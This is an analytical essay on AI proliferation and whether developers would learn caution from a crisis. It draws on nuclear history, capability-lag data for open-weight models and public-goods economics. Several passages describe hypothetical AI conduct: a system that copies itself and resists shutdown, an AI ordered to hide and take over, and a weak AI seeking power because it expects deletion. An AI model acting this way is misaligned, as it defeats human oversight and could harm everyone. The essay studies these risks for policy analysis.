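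Knowing about the Cold War did not help either country much. Bell and Miller quote Naeem Salik, a Pakistani specialist, who says that Pakistan's thinking about how to use its weapons lagged far behind its work on building them, despite "the advantage of hindsight". One reason was that secrecy discouraged discussion even inside the government. *Nuclear Emulation* (Tasleem and Dalton, 2019) finds that Pakistan borrowed NATO's concepts without resolving the dilemmas that came with them. NATO had planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war, but never settled how to do that without being destroyed itself. Indian scholars in Khan and Jacobs's project objected that Cold War models did not fit an enemy willing to use terrorism. They had a point, but any country that acquires nuclear weapons later can find some difference to justify ignoring an old lesson.

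As with the superpowers, the more hopeful evidence concerns control. After A. Q. Khan's smuggling network came to light, Pakistan worked hard to build a tightly managed command system, according to Khan and Jacobs. India and Pakistan also made a sustained effort at détente from 2003 to 2008. The Stimson Center says a later book by Salik expresses confidence in Pakistan's handling of its weapons. Bell and Miller are less reassured, because Pakistan has also moved towards letting commanders use nuclear weapons quickly in a crisis, perhaps without an order from political leaders.

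### Whether each newcomer has to start again

A more optimistic reading of South Asia is that India and Pakistan were new to nuclear weapons and would settle down with time. Horowitz (2009) tested this idea in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* by comparing states' behaviour in militarised disputes with how long they had had nuclear weapons. Such disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. He found that acquiring nuclear weapons makes a state significantly more likely to answer challenges with military threats or action, and to have its own challenges answered that way. Both effects reverse as the years pass.

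This could mean that experienced nuclear states are more cautious, or that they are better at coercion, because rivals may give in more often to a state that has learned which threats will work. According to Bell and Miller, Horowitz's explanation is that experience teaches leaders when their arsenals are likely to make a difference. Rivals may reciprocate fewer challenges from a state that has learned this, even if it has not become any less aggressive.

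The statistics have other limits. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so even a large number of disputes comes from very few countries. The effect of having the weapons for longer is also hard to separate from other changes over the same years, including the course of the Cold War. States tend to seek the bomb when they have a dangerous enemy, and that conflict may also explain the fighting after they build it. Research published by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that the risk of being attacked rises as a state gets closer to the bomb and drops sharply once it has one. In a study that begins at acquisition, the end of an existing conflict could therefore look like the effect of experience.

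Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, attributes the change to fear. In laboratory studies, frightened people take fewer risks afterwards, provided they think they have some control over what frightened them. Cohen argues that leaders of ambitious new nuclear states behave the same way. They cause a crisis by trying to use the weapons to get what they want, and become cautious only if they come to believe that nuclear war may be hours or days away.

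Cohen's three main cases are the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan. From 1959 the Soviet Union could reliably hit the United States with missiles, and Khrushchev took large risks over Berlin and Cuba until he feared imminent war in October 1962. "Of course I was scared," he said that December. After the crisis he left West Berlin alone and made concessions in the stalled test ban talks. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and fought Soviet troops over a disputed river island in 1969. Mao then feared a nuclear strike so much that China's leaders left Beijing and people across the country dug tunnels. China has not used force against the Soviet Union or Russia since. Pakistan had a bomb by about 1990, but President Pervez Musharraf did not fear imminent nuclear war until May 2002, when he hardly slept. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, then fell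 almost to their pre-1990 level by 2012.

Cohen thinks leaders cannot learn the lesson from somebody else's crisis, because reading history cannot have the same effect as fear, and that each new nuclear state therefore has to go through a dangerous period of its own. In the three cases, that period lasted roughly three, five and twelve years. This would make a technology with many actors very dangerous, because each would need its own narrow escape. The condition about control matters too. Cohen advised the United States against threatening to overthrow a nuclear-armed Iranian government, because leaders who think they are doomed anyway have no reason to be careful. An AI company may similarly feel that it has little control if it expects its rivals to go ahead whatever it does.

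Three cases are not many, though, and each has other possible explanations. The United States was pressing Musharraf to stop supporting militants during the months when he was most afraid. Cohen admits that the two influences are hard to separate, but replies that Pakistan largely ignored the pressure and later released many of the militants it had arrested. He also concedes that fear may not explain how the first nuclear powers behaved in the 1940s and 1950s. What a leader learns may also be lost when that leader leaves office. Musharraf resigned in August 2008, and the Mumbai attack came three months later.

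Cohen (2017), in *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options*, predicted the same sequence for Kim Jong Un. More dangerous crises would come first, and Kim would moderate later if he felt both fear and some control. That moderation is not yet obvious. In 2022 North Korea passed a law that allows it to use nuclear weapons first.

### Would more nuclear states make war likelier?

The best-known debate about the spread of nuclear weapons to more states is between Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan. In a 1981 paper subtitled "More May Be Better", Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make governments cautious because even a small chance of retaliation is too much to risk. He thought minor nuclear states would be especially cautious, since they would have even better reasons than great powers to avoid fighting. If deterrence failed, he expected that both sides would probably de-escalate quickly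 because they would be desperate to avoid attacks on their cities.

Sagan objects that governments do not act like a single rational person. The armed forces that run nuclear weapons follow routines and have their own biases and interests, and complicated systems break down in ways nobody planned for. More nuclear states therefore mean more chances for an accident or a miscalculation, even if no leader wants a war.

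In Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), the arms control expert Michael Krepon calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz "a completely unfair fight", since Sagan needs to be right only once and Waltz must be right every time. The remark is fair if a single event would ruin everyone. It is less fair to Waltz if a nuclear accident could stay limited, or if more nuclear states would also prevent some large conventional wars. In either case, one failure would be terrible, but it would not prove that the world would have been better off with fewer nuclear states.

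South Asia offers evidence for both sides. Kargil was a war between two minor nuclear states, which is hard to explain on Waltz's argument, but it stayed limited and neither side used nuclear weapons. Khalid Kidwai, the general who long ran Pakistan's nuclear programme, took Waltz's side in a 2015 speech, saying that nuclear weapons had made war as an instrument of policy "near redundant" (quoted in Tasleem 2016, *Pakistan's Nuclear Use Doctrine*). The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2019 and 2025 makes his claim harder to believe.

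Even Waltz's optimism depends on nuclear weapons spreading slowly. He preferred a gradual spread to none. He also preferred it to a rapid one, because new owners need time "to learn to live with them". He thought it was safe to assume a gradual spread, and for nuclear weapons it has been, with nine nuclear states after eighty years. That assumption would not hold for a technology that many actors could acquire within a few years.

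### Learning, deterrence, settled disputes and luck

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't show that governments learned. Deterrence might have kept the peace from the beginning, the main quarrels might have ended, or the world might have been lucky. Looking at when governments changed their behaviour helps to tell these explanations apart.

Deterrence alone does not easily explain why Khrushchev gave up on Berlin and Cuba. As Cohen points out, the military balance hardly changed between 1962 and 1963, so it cannot explain why his behaviour did. *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis, compares learning with the nuclear balance, the Soviet quarrel with China and domestic politics as explanations for Khrushchev's behaviour, and concludes that leaders are most likely to learn after a formative event such as the Cuban crisis. Deterrence is a better explanation for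 the 1970s. By then the Soviet Union had built as many long-range missiles as the United States, and both sides would have had good reason to be careful even if nobody had learned anything since 1962.

When relations worsened again in the early 1980s, the danger should have returned if governments had been calm only because they had settled their disputes, but not if they had learned caution. It partly returned, as Able Archer showed. But neither superpower tried anything as reckless as secretly moving missiles to Cuba, which suggests that some of the caution had lasted.

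Luck cannot explain why governments installed locks or a hotline, but it may explain much of why deterrence has never been fully tested. The Soviet officer who ignored the alarm in 1983 was breaking the rules, so the outcome owed little to what his government had learned. The long peace is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the Cuban crisis, the chance of getting through all 64 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 64, or about 53 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 94 per cent. Someone who first thought the two yearly figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by less than two to one.

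## How many actors can build frontier or near-frontier AI?

Nine governments have nuclear weapons, but the comparable number for AI depends on what an actor must be able to do to be counted. Three companies make the best public models, perhaps ten more can make models some months behind, and anyone with a good gaming computer can download a weaker model and modify it. The table gives approximate numbers for December 2026, the last of which is little more than a guess.

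| What the actor can do | Who | Rough number | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier model | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 (5 with Meta and xAI) | United States |
| Build a near-frontier model | Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a few others | about 10 | Mainly the United States and China |
| Publish the weights of a large model | Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Amazon and others | about 10 | China, the United States, France and the EU |
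| Download a model, modify it and run it | Companies, universities, criminals, hobbyists | probably millions | Almost all of them |

### From the frontier to the gaming computer

The strongest public models at the end of 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three companies were already close in spring 2026, when the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about 159, 157 and 156. Meta's Muse Spark was just behind at 155. Elon Musk's xAI arguably reached the frontier too, since its Grok 4 slightly outperformed OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023.

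Most near-frontier developers are Chinese. In April 2026 the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai scored between 150 and 152, about the same as GPT-5 in August 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were building leading open-weight models. A company does not have to be very large to do this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and reports that Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025.

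Several other developers published the weights of large models in 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) describes it as by far the largest open-weight model to date. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. OpenAI and Google also publish weights, but only for weaker models. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 141 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later, scored 150.

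Far more people can modify a model than can build one. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, report. Most of these are presumably variants of a much smaller number of originals. The largest models are too big for a home computer. Even if each of Kimi K3's parameters took up only half a byte, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than forty of the best gaming cards can hold. People who want to use such a model can rent servers, though, and the cost is low. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading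 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Smaller models can run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. Epoch's later scores suggest that the finding still held in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and fits on such a card after compression. It scored 145, between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), which put it ten to twelve months behind the frontier. The score is for the version that Alibaba hosts, and a compressed copy at home might do a little worse.

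Even if a crisis persuaded every developer to stop building more dangerous models, the people in the bottom row of the table would still have any models they had already downloaded.

### How far behind the followers are

The capability lag is how long a capability takes to reach a given group of models, such as open-weight ones, after it first appears in any model. It sets a rough limit on how long leading developers and governments have to respond to a new danger before many others can reproduce it.

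Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The test was lenient because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

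Open-weight models lag further behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, on tests that developers cannot see in advance. One way to measure the lag is to count the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. Across 17 benchmarks, this method gives a lag of roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that some open-weight developers train their models towards the public tests, though technical faults at the companies that host the models may also exaggerate the lag on private tests. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models according to DeepSeek's own results, but about eight months behind according to CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones.

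The lag also differs between skills. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks, and from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. CAISI's assessment puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber capabilities but six months behind overall. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. This may be why the estimated cyber lag was longer by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index in October 2026. GLM-5.3 could still turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

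All these estimates measure how long ago frontier models were at the level open models have reached now. Open models will take longer than that to reach today's frontier if the leaders have just pulled ahead. scaling01 put Kimi K3 between four and five and a half months behind on Epoch's index, but projected that Moonshot would need nearly nine months to match Mythos Preview. That projection is much less certain because it extrapolates from past trends.

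Unreleased models make the true lag longer still. Epoch can score a model only when enough public results exist, and the leading companies keep some of their best models back. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. On scaling01's projection, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview ten months after that first access. An earlier model, GPT-4, finished training 218 days before its release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Open-weight developers also take some time to release what they have trained, so only the difference between the two delays should be added to the lag. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month.

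Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI history into three eras and find that open models take about half as long in each new era to match its first leading closed model, though three eras are too few to establish a trend. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose slightly, from three months up to October 2025 to four in 2026, and the 17 benchmarks suggest that the lag has been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. These findings are compatible, since open models can match last year's leader sooner while the current leader also pulls ahead faster.

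Whether open-weight models lag the frontier by four months or ten matters little for crisis-driven restraint. The nuclear leaders Cohen studied took three to twelve years to become cautious. If AI developers learned at that speed, open-weight models would have the capability that caused a crisis long before the developers finished learning from it.

### How capability spreads

A follower can copy much of what a leader has worked out. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and gossip, and just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering,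 several other companies had similar models within months, and some of them used several times less computing power.

Followers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice loosely called distillation. Google says one actor sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy it, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

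Distillation works less well when the new model is much smaller than the old one. R1 solved 80 per cent of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29 per cent. Distillation also requires access to the better model, so a developer can prevent it by keeping its best models to itself. That would protect its lead but leave outsiders knowing less about what the best models can do.

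Stealing a frontier model's weights would be faster than either method. The thief would have the finished product and would need only enough computers to run it, whereas A. Q. Khan's customers bought only designs and parts.

As costs fall, more actors can afford each level of capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of using a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, by 2029 it would cost about as much to train a model as good as the best of 2024 as to buy a family car. Kembery admits that progress in shrinking models could reach a limit before then.

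Releasing a model's weights spreads its capabilities furthest, because anyone can then get the finished model legally and for free. Licence restrictions on its use are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues note that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though Meta's terms banned military use.

Companies change their minds about releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but by 2026 Meta was moving towards closed ones. Baidu went the other way and released an open model after DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. The millions of actors at the bottom of the table depend on the decisions of about ten organisations in the row above. This helps the hopeful argument somewhat, because ten organisations are much easier to persuade than millions of people. But each of the ten can supply everyone else, so persuading nine of them might achieve little.

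### What keeps the frontier small

Computing power is the main reason so few companies build frontier models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI's lead over them was even larger. Developers use most of their computing power on experiments to find out what works, rather than on final training runs. Leading companies will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. In a dataset of AI supercomputers that Epoch published in 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China had 15 per cent. American controls on chip exports make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up.

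Epoch doubts that clever ideas can make up for a follower's tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Leaders can copy their rivals' ideas too, especially when those rivals publish their models. Even if a follower understood a new method the day it appeared, it might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Epoch thinks distillation probably makes the gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. Leading companies can also use their own models to speed up research, which may widen their lead in the next few years.

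This is good evidence that the frontier will stay small, but much weaker evidence that dangerous capabilities will stay with a few companies. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). OpenAI used perhaps eleven times as much for GPT-5, although Epoch calls that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. A follower that is willing to arrive late therefore needs much less computing power than a leader.

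The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed this threshold by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed one ten times higher. But it forecasts little change in the number of models close to the largest one. Its central forecast is about 15 models each year within a factor of ten of the largest, and about seven within a factor of three. There will be fewer developers than models, since a large company usually trains several.

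Which forecast matters depends on what makes a model dangerous. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help design a pandemic virus, the number of actors that can build a dangerous model will keep growing. If the danger comes mainly from whoever is ahead, that number will stay small. The objection from numbers therefore depends on the first view. Someone who holds the second could reasonably expect a crisis to reach every actor that matters.

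Counts based on training compute also miss some developers of frontier or near-frontier AI. Kimi K2.5 was below the EU's threshold, as were the models that Z.ai and DeepSeek released in December 2025. Developers often do not disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI has to search benchmark rankings for suspiciously good scores to find unreported large models. This gets harder over time because an efficient model can score well without being large.

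### Few governments, many jurisdictions

AI looks much more like nuclear weapons if we count governments instead of companies. The United States has legal authority over every company that has reached the frontier, and the United States and China between them have authority over nearly all near-frontier developers. About the same number of governments mattered in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If both governments learned from an AI crisis and were willing to control their companies, most developers would have to accept limits even if they had learned nothing themselves.

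Governments have so far used little of this authority on open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the US had no enforceable rules specific to them, and that China's rules on generative AI mostly covered content, intellectual property and users' rights. The EU had gone further, asking developers in a voluntary code to take safety measures before any release. In 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but as of August it did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

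The small number of governments involved would be an advantage only if they acted before a model was released. The US and Chinese governments can each stop their own companies from publishing a model's weights. Once someone in Brazil or Nigeria has downloaded the weights, neither government has much control over what that person does with them.

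## Is one actor's failure enough for disaster?

The number of AI actors would matter much less if everyone else could withstand whatever one careless developer or downloader did. Whether they could depends on how separate actors' precautions combine to protect everyone. Economists have studied this as a public goods problem. Public goods, such as clean air, benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them.

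### How separate efforts combine

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other cases that matter in practice. In a weakest-link problem, the smallest contribution determines how safe everyone is, while in a best-shot problem only the largest contribution counts.

Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air depends on every country's total emissions, so one country's success or failure in cutting them makes a small difference. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated that person's contacts, the disease would still exist. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem,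 because one country could do it for everyone and would have good reason to, even if it had to pay for all of it.

In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett warns that a treaty may be the wrong tool for a weakest-link problem, because everyone has to take part. Where countries differ a lot, he expects that some will have to pay others to do their share. Payment would work for an AI developer that wants to test its models properly and cannot afford to, but not for one that thinks the tests are pointless.

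Hirshleifer found that people left to themselves come closer to doing what is best for the group in weakest-link problems than in problems where efforts add up or only the best effort counts. In those other problems, a person can relax and still benefit from other people's work, but anyone who relaxes in a weakest-link problem loses the protection too. Hirshleifer thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

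In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian analyzed how a system's reliability changes as more people join. Suppose they all value reliability equally, but some find it harder to be careful. In a weakest-link system, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person, so the person who finds it hardest sets the standard for everyone. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the person who finds it easiest does the work. A larger group will usually have a wider range of people at both extremes, so adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable and a sum-of-efforts system more reliable.

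In Varian's model, though, adding people to a weakest-link system makes no difference if everyone is identical. The harm comes from the greater variety in a larger group. This is slightly encouraging, because a crisis that led ten developers to adopt the same high standard would remove much of the problem. But the model leaves out bad luck, which could cause any of ten equally careful developers to fail. It also assumes that everyone wants the system to work, which is reasonable for most AI companies but not for terrorists.

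### Three dangers from AI

Suppose a developer loses control of a highly capable system, which copies itself onto other computers and resists attempts to stop it. One careless developer is enough for disaster if people cannot shut the system down in time and nobody has another system that could contain it. If somebody does have such a system, this becomes a best-shot problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the strongest defender.

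When an attacker misuses an open-weight model, the careless actor is the developer that released it. A single release is enough for disaster if at least one person who obtains the model wants to cause mass harm, if the model gives that person help they could not get elsewhere, and if one attack can do enormous damage before anyone stops it. Biological attacks are more likely to meet the last condition than cyberattacks, because a contagious pathogen can spread around the world from one place. Most cyberattacks hurt only organisations with a particular flaw in their systems, so each organisation that fixes the flaw reduces the total damage. An attack on a power grid, or on software that nearly everyone uses, would fall in between.

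Many smaller failures could also add up to serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of a free press among such harms. They think these matter more than the catastrophic risks if AI develops like earlier technologies. One careless actor couldn't cause harm on this scale unless a large part of the world depended on its products. If only half the actors learned from a crisis, that would still prevent roughly half the harm, which isn't true of a weakest-link problem.

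Still, it may be hard to teach even half of them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an action that saves nearly anybody who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a different thought experiment, his best known in this debate, Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not remove all the glass and batteries, and they could not keep the method secret for long because other scientists would rediscover it. Sooner or later, people would destroy many cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

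Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful to some degree). His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

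The semi-anarchic condition has three features. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

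Ease of use matters less when a single use of a technology does more damage. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that could kill billions with one release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause devastation would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. If the number required is equally likely to lie anywhere from one to a million on a logarithmic scale, halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster on only about a twentieth of that scale.

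Crisis-driven restraint works very poorly when mass destruction is easy. In that case, Bostrom writes, one actor's decision to be more cautious does "basically nothing". A crisis may even make things worse, because after the first city was destroyed, everyone would know it could be done, and more people would probably think of doing it.

Bostrom also considers disasters that nobody intends. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Even an expert, careful team can make a mistake like this. If a technology could destroy the world by accident, having only one such team work on it would not make everyone safe.

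Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson objects, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worries about basing policy on extreme cases. Hanson's point counts against people who say the world is already moving steadily towards "easy nukes". It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, because a black ball could appear without a trend leading up to it. Bostrom's thought experiment can't show that AI is a black ball, though, because that would take an argument about AI itself.

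Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most pessimistic answer in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train today's models without designing their inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can therefore choose what a superhuman system would end up pursuing, and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. On this view, a careful developer is about as dangerous as a careless one because neither knows how to build such a system safely. Avoiding disaster would therefore require everyone who could build one to refrain.

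*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on an online forum, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption, that developers do learn to make AI systems obey their owners. It predicts that more and more people will own systems that can improve themselves, until somebody orders one to hide, grow more capable and take over. Better network security might not prevent this, because the system could build robot factories out of sight, underground if necessary, and develop new weapons there. Each step is possible in principle, but all of them have to succeed while other people with similar systems are watching for such attempts. The argument is much stronger if a hidden system can improve itself quickly with few resources than if it needs a data centre and a steady supply of chips.

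### Why one failure might not be enough

One actor's failure may not be enough for disaster, because a careless actor's system may be too weak to defeat everyone else. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, another forum essay, argues that the first systems that try to gain power may well be no match for humanity. Such a system might try anyway if it expected its developer to delete it, wanted something short of world domination, or misjudged its chances. A failed attempt would be close to the alarming but survivable crisis that hopeful people have in mind. It would help only if people recognised it as an attempt to gain power, and the failure of a weak system would show little about how to stop a strong one.

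In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner says she thinks trying to keep dangerous models out of other people's hands indefinitely would fail, and would become increasingly oppressive as it did. People who worry about misuse often conclude that such control is necessary. She accepts most of their premises, including that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people.

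Toner argues that misuse depends on a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice to engineer smallpox, and that more people can afford that level every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Ordinary soil contains a little uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

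Toner therefore proposes using the capability lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build better systems for detecting outbreaks. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability somewhat, or by predicting it sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach because controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The aim is to reduce the expected harm once a capability has spread.

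Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep the technology out of others' hands, in favor of resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so safeguards inside the model will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message. Similarly, somebody planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get.

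*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that defenders often gain more from AI than attackers do, because defenders can examine their own systems from the inside and fix flaws first. It notes that for years automated tools have been better than any human at finding some software flaws. These tools were free to everyone and became a normal part of defence. The essay admits that some earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites, and expects schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

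Restrictions could also make a careless actor harder to detect. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if countries without large data centres lose legal access to open models, many of their users will turn to informal channels and foreign providers that nobody monitors. That is a good reason to offer these users a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored computers, but a weaker reason to release the most dangerous models, which would also reach people nobody could supervise.

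When there are many actors, resilience has an important advantage: it can turn a weakest-link problem among AI developers into a sum-of-efforts problem among defenders. It requires action by thousands of hospitals, laboratories and local governments, but a hospital that fails to protect itself mostly harms its own patients, so every hospital that does better is a gain. RAND makes the related point that individuals, firms and local authorities can all contribute without waiting for a national AI policy.

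This works only if the damage from each failure stays contained. A pathogen would spread beyond the town that failed to prepare, although good preparations elsewhere would slow it down. Loss of control over AI is an even harder case. Toner says her argument does not cover it, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would protect against AI systems that act against their users' wishes, but they regard a catastrophe of that kind as speculative. They concede that promoting open models might unleash an out-of-control superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. Disagreements about resilience are therefore often about whether an AI system could become powerful enough to get past all the defences at once.

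### A careless actor six months behind, and one in the lead

The two sides are easier to compare if we fix how capable the careless actor is. We assume its AI is six months behind the frontier, which is roughly the lag of the best open-weight models. The table gives a judgement for each danger, assuming everyone else is fairly careful.

| Danger | Careless actor is six months behind | Careless actor leads |
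|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Probably not enough, unless attack is much easier than defence or the system can improve quickly in hiding | Could be enough if the lead is large |
| Biological attack | Could be enough if defences take longer than six months to build | Could be enough, with little time to prepare |
| Cyberattack | Serious harm to whoever has not updated their systems | Wider harm, since nobody has found the flaws first |
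| Many smaller failures | Not enough | Enough only if much of the world relies on its products |

The best case for the defenders is when the careless actor is behind, because several other developers have stronger systems and have had half a year to study what the weaker one can do. If the weaker system escaped, the defenders could use better AI to find it, and they would also have far more computers, money and legal authority than it would.

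But a better model does not protect anyone until somebody uses it. Epoch AI's Firefox test of GLM-5.3 illustrates this. The defenders had found the flaws first, but an attacker with a weaker model could still have exploited them because of a slow update.

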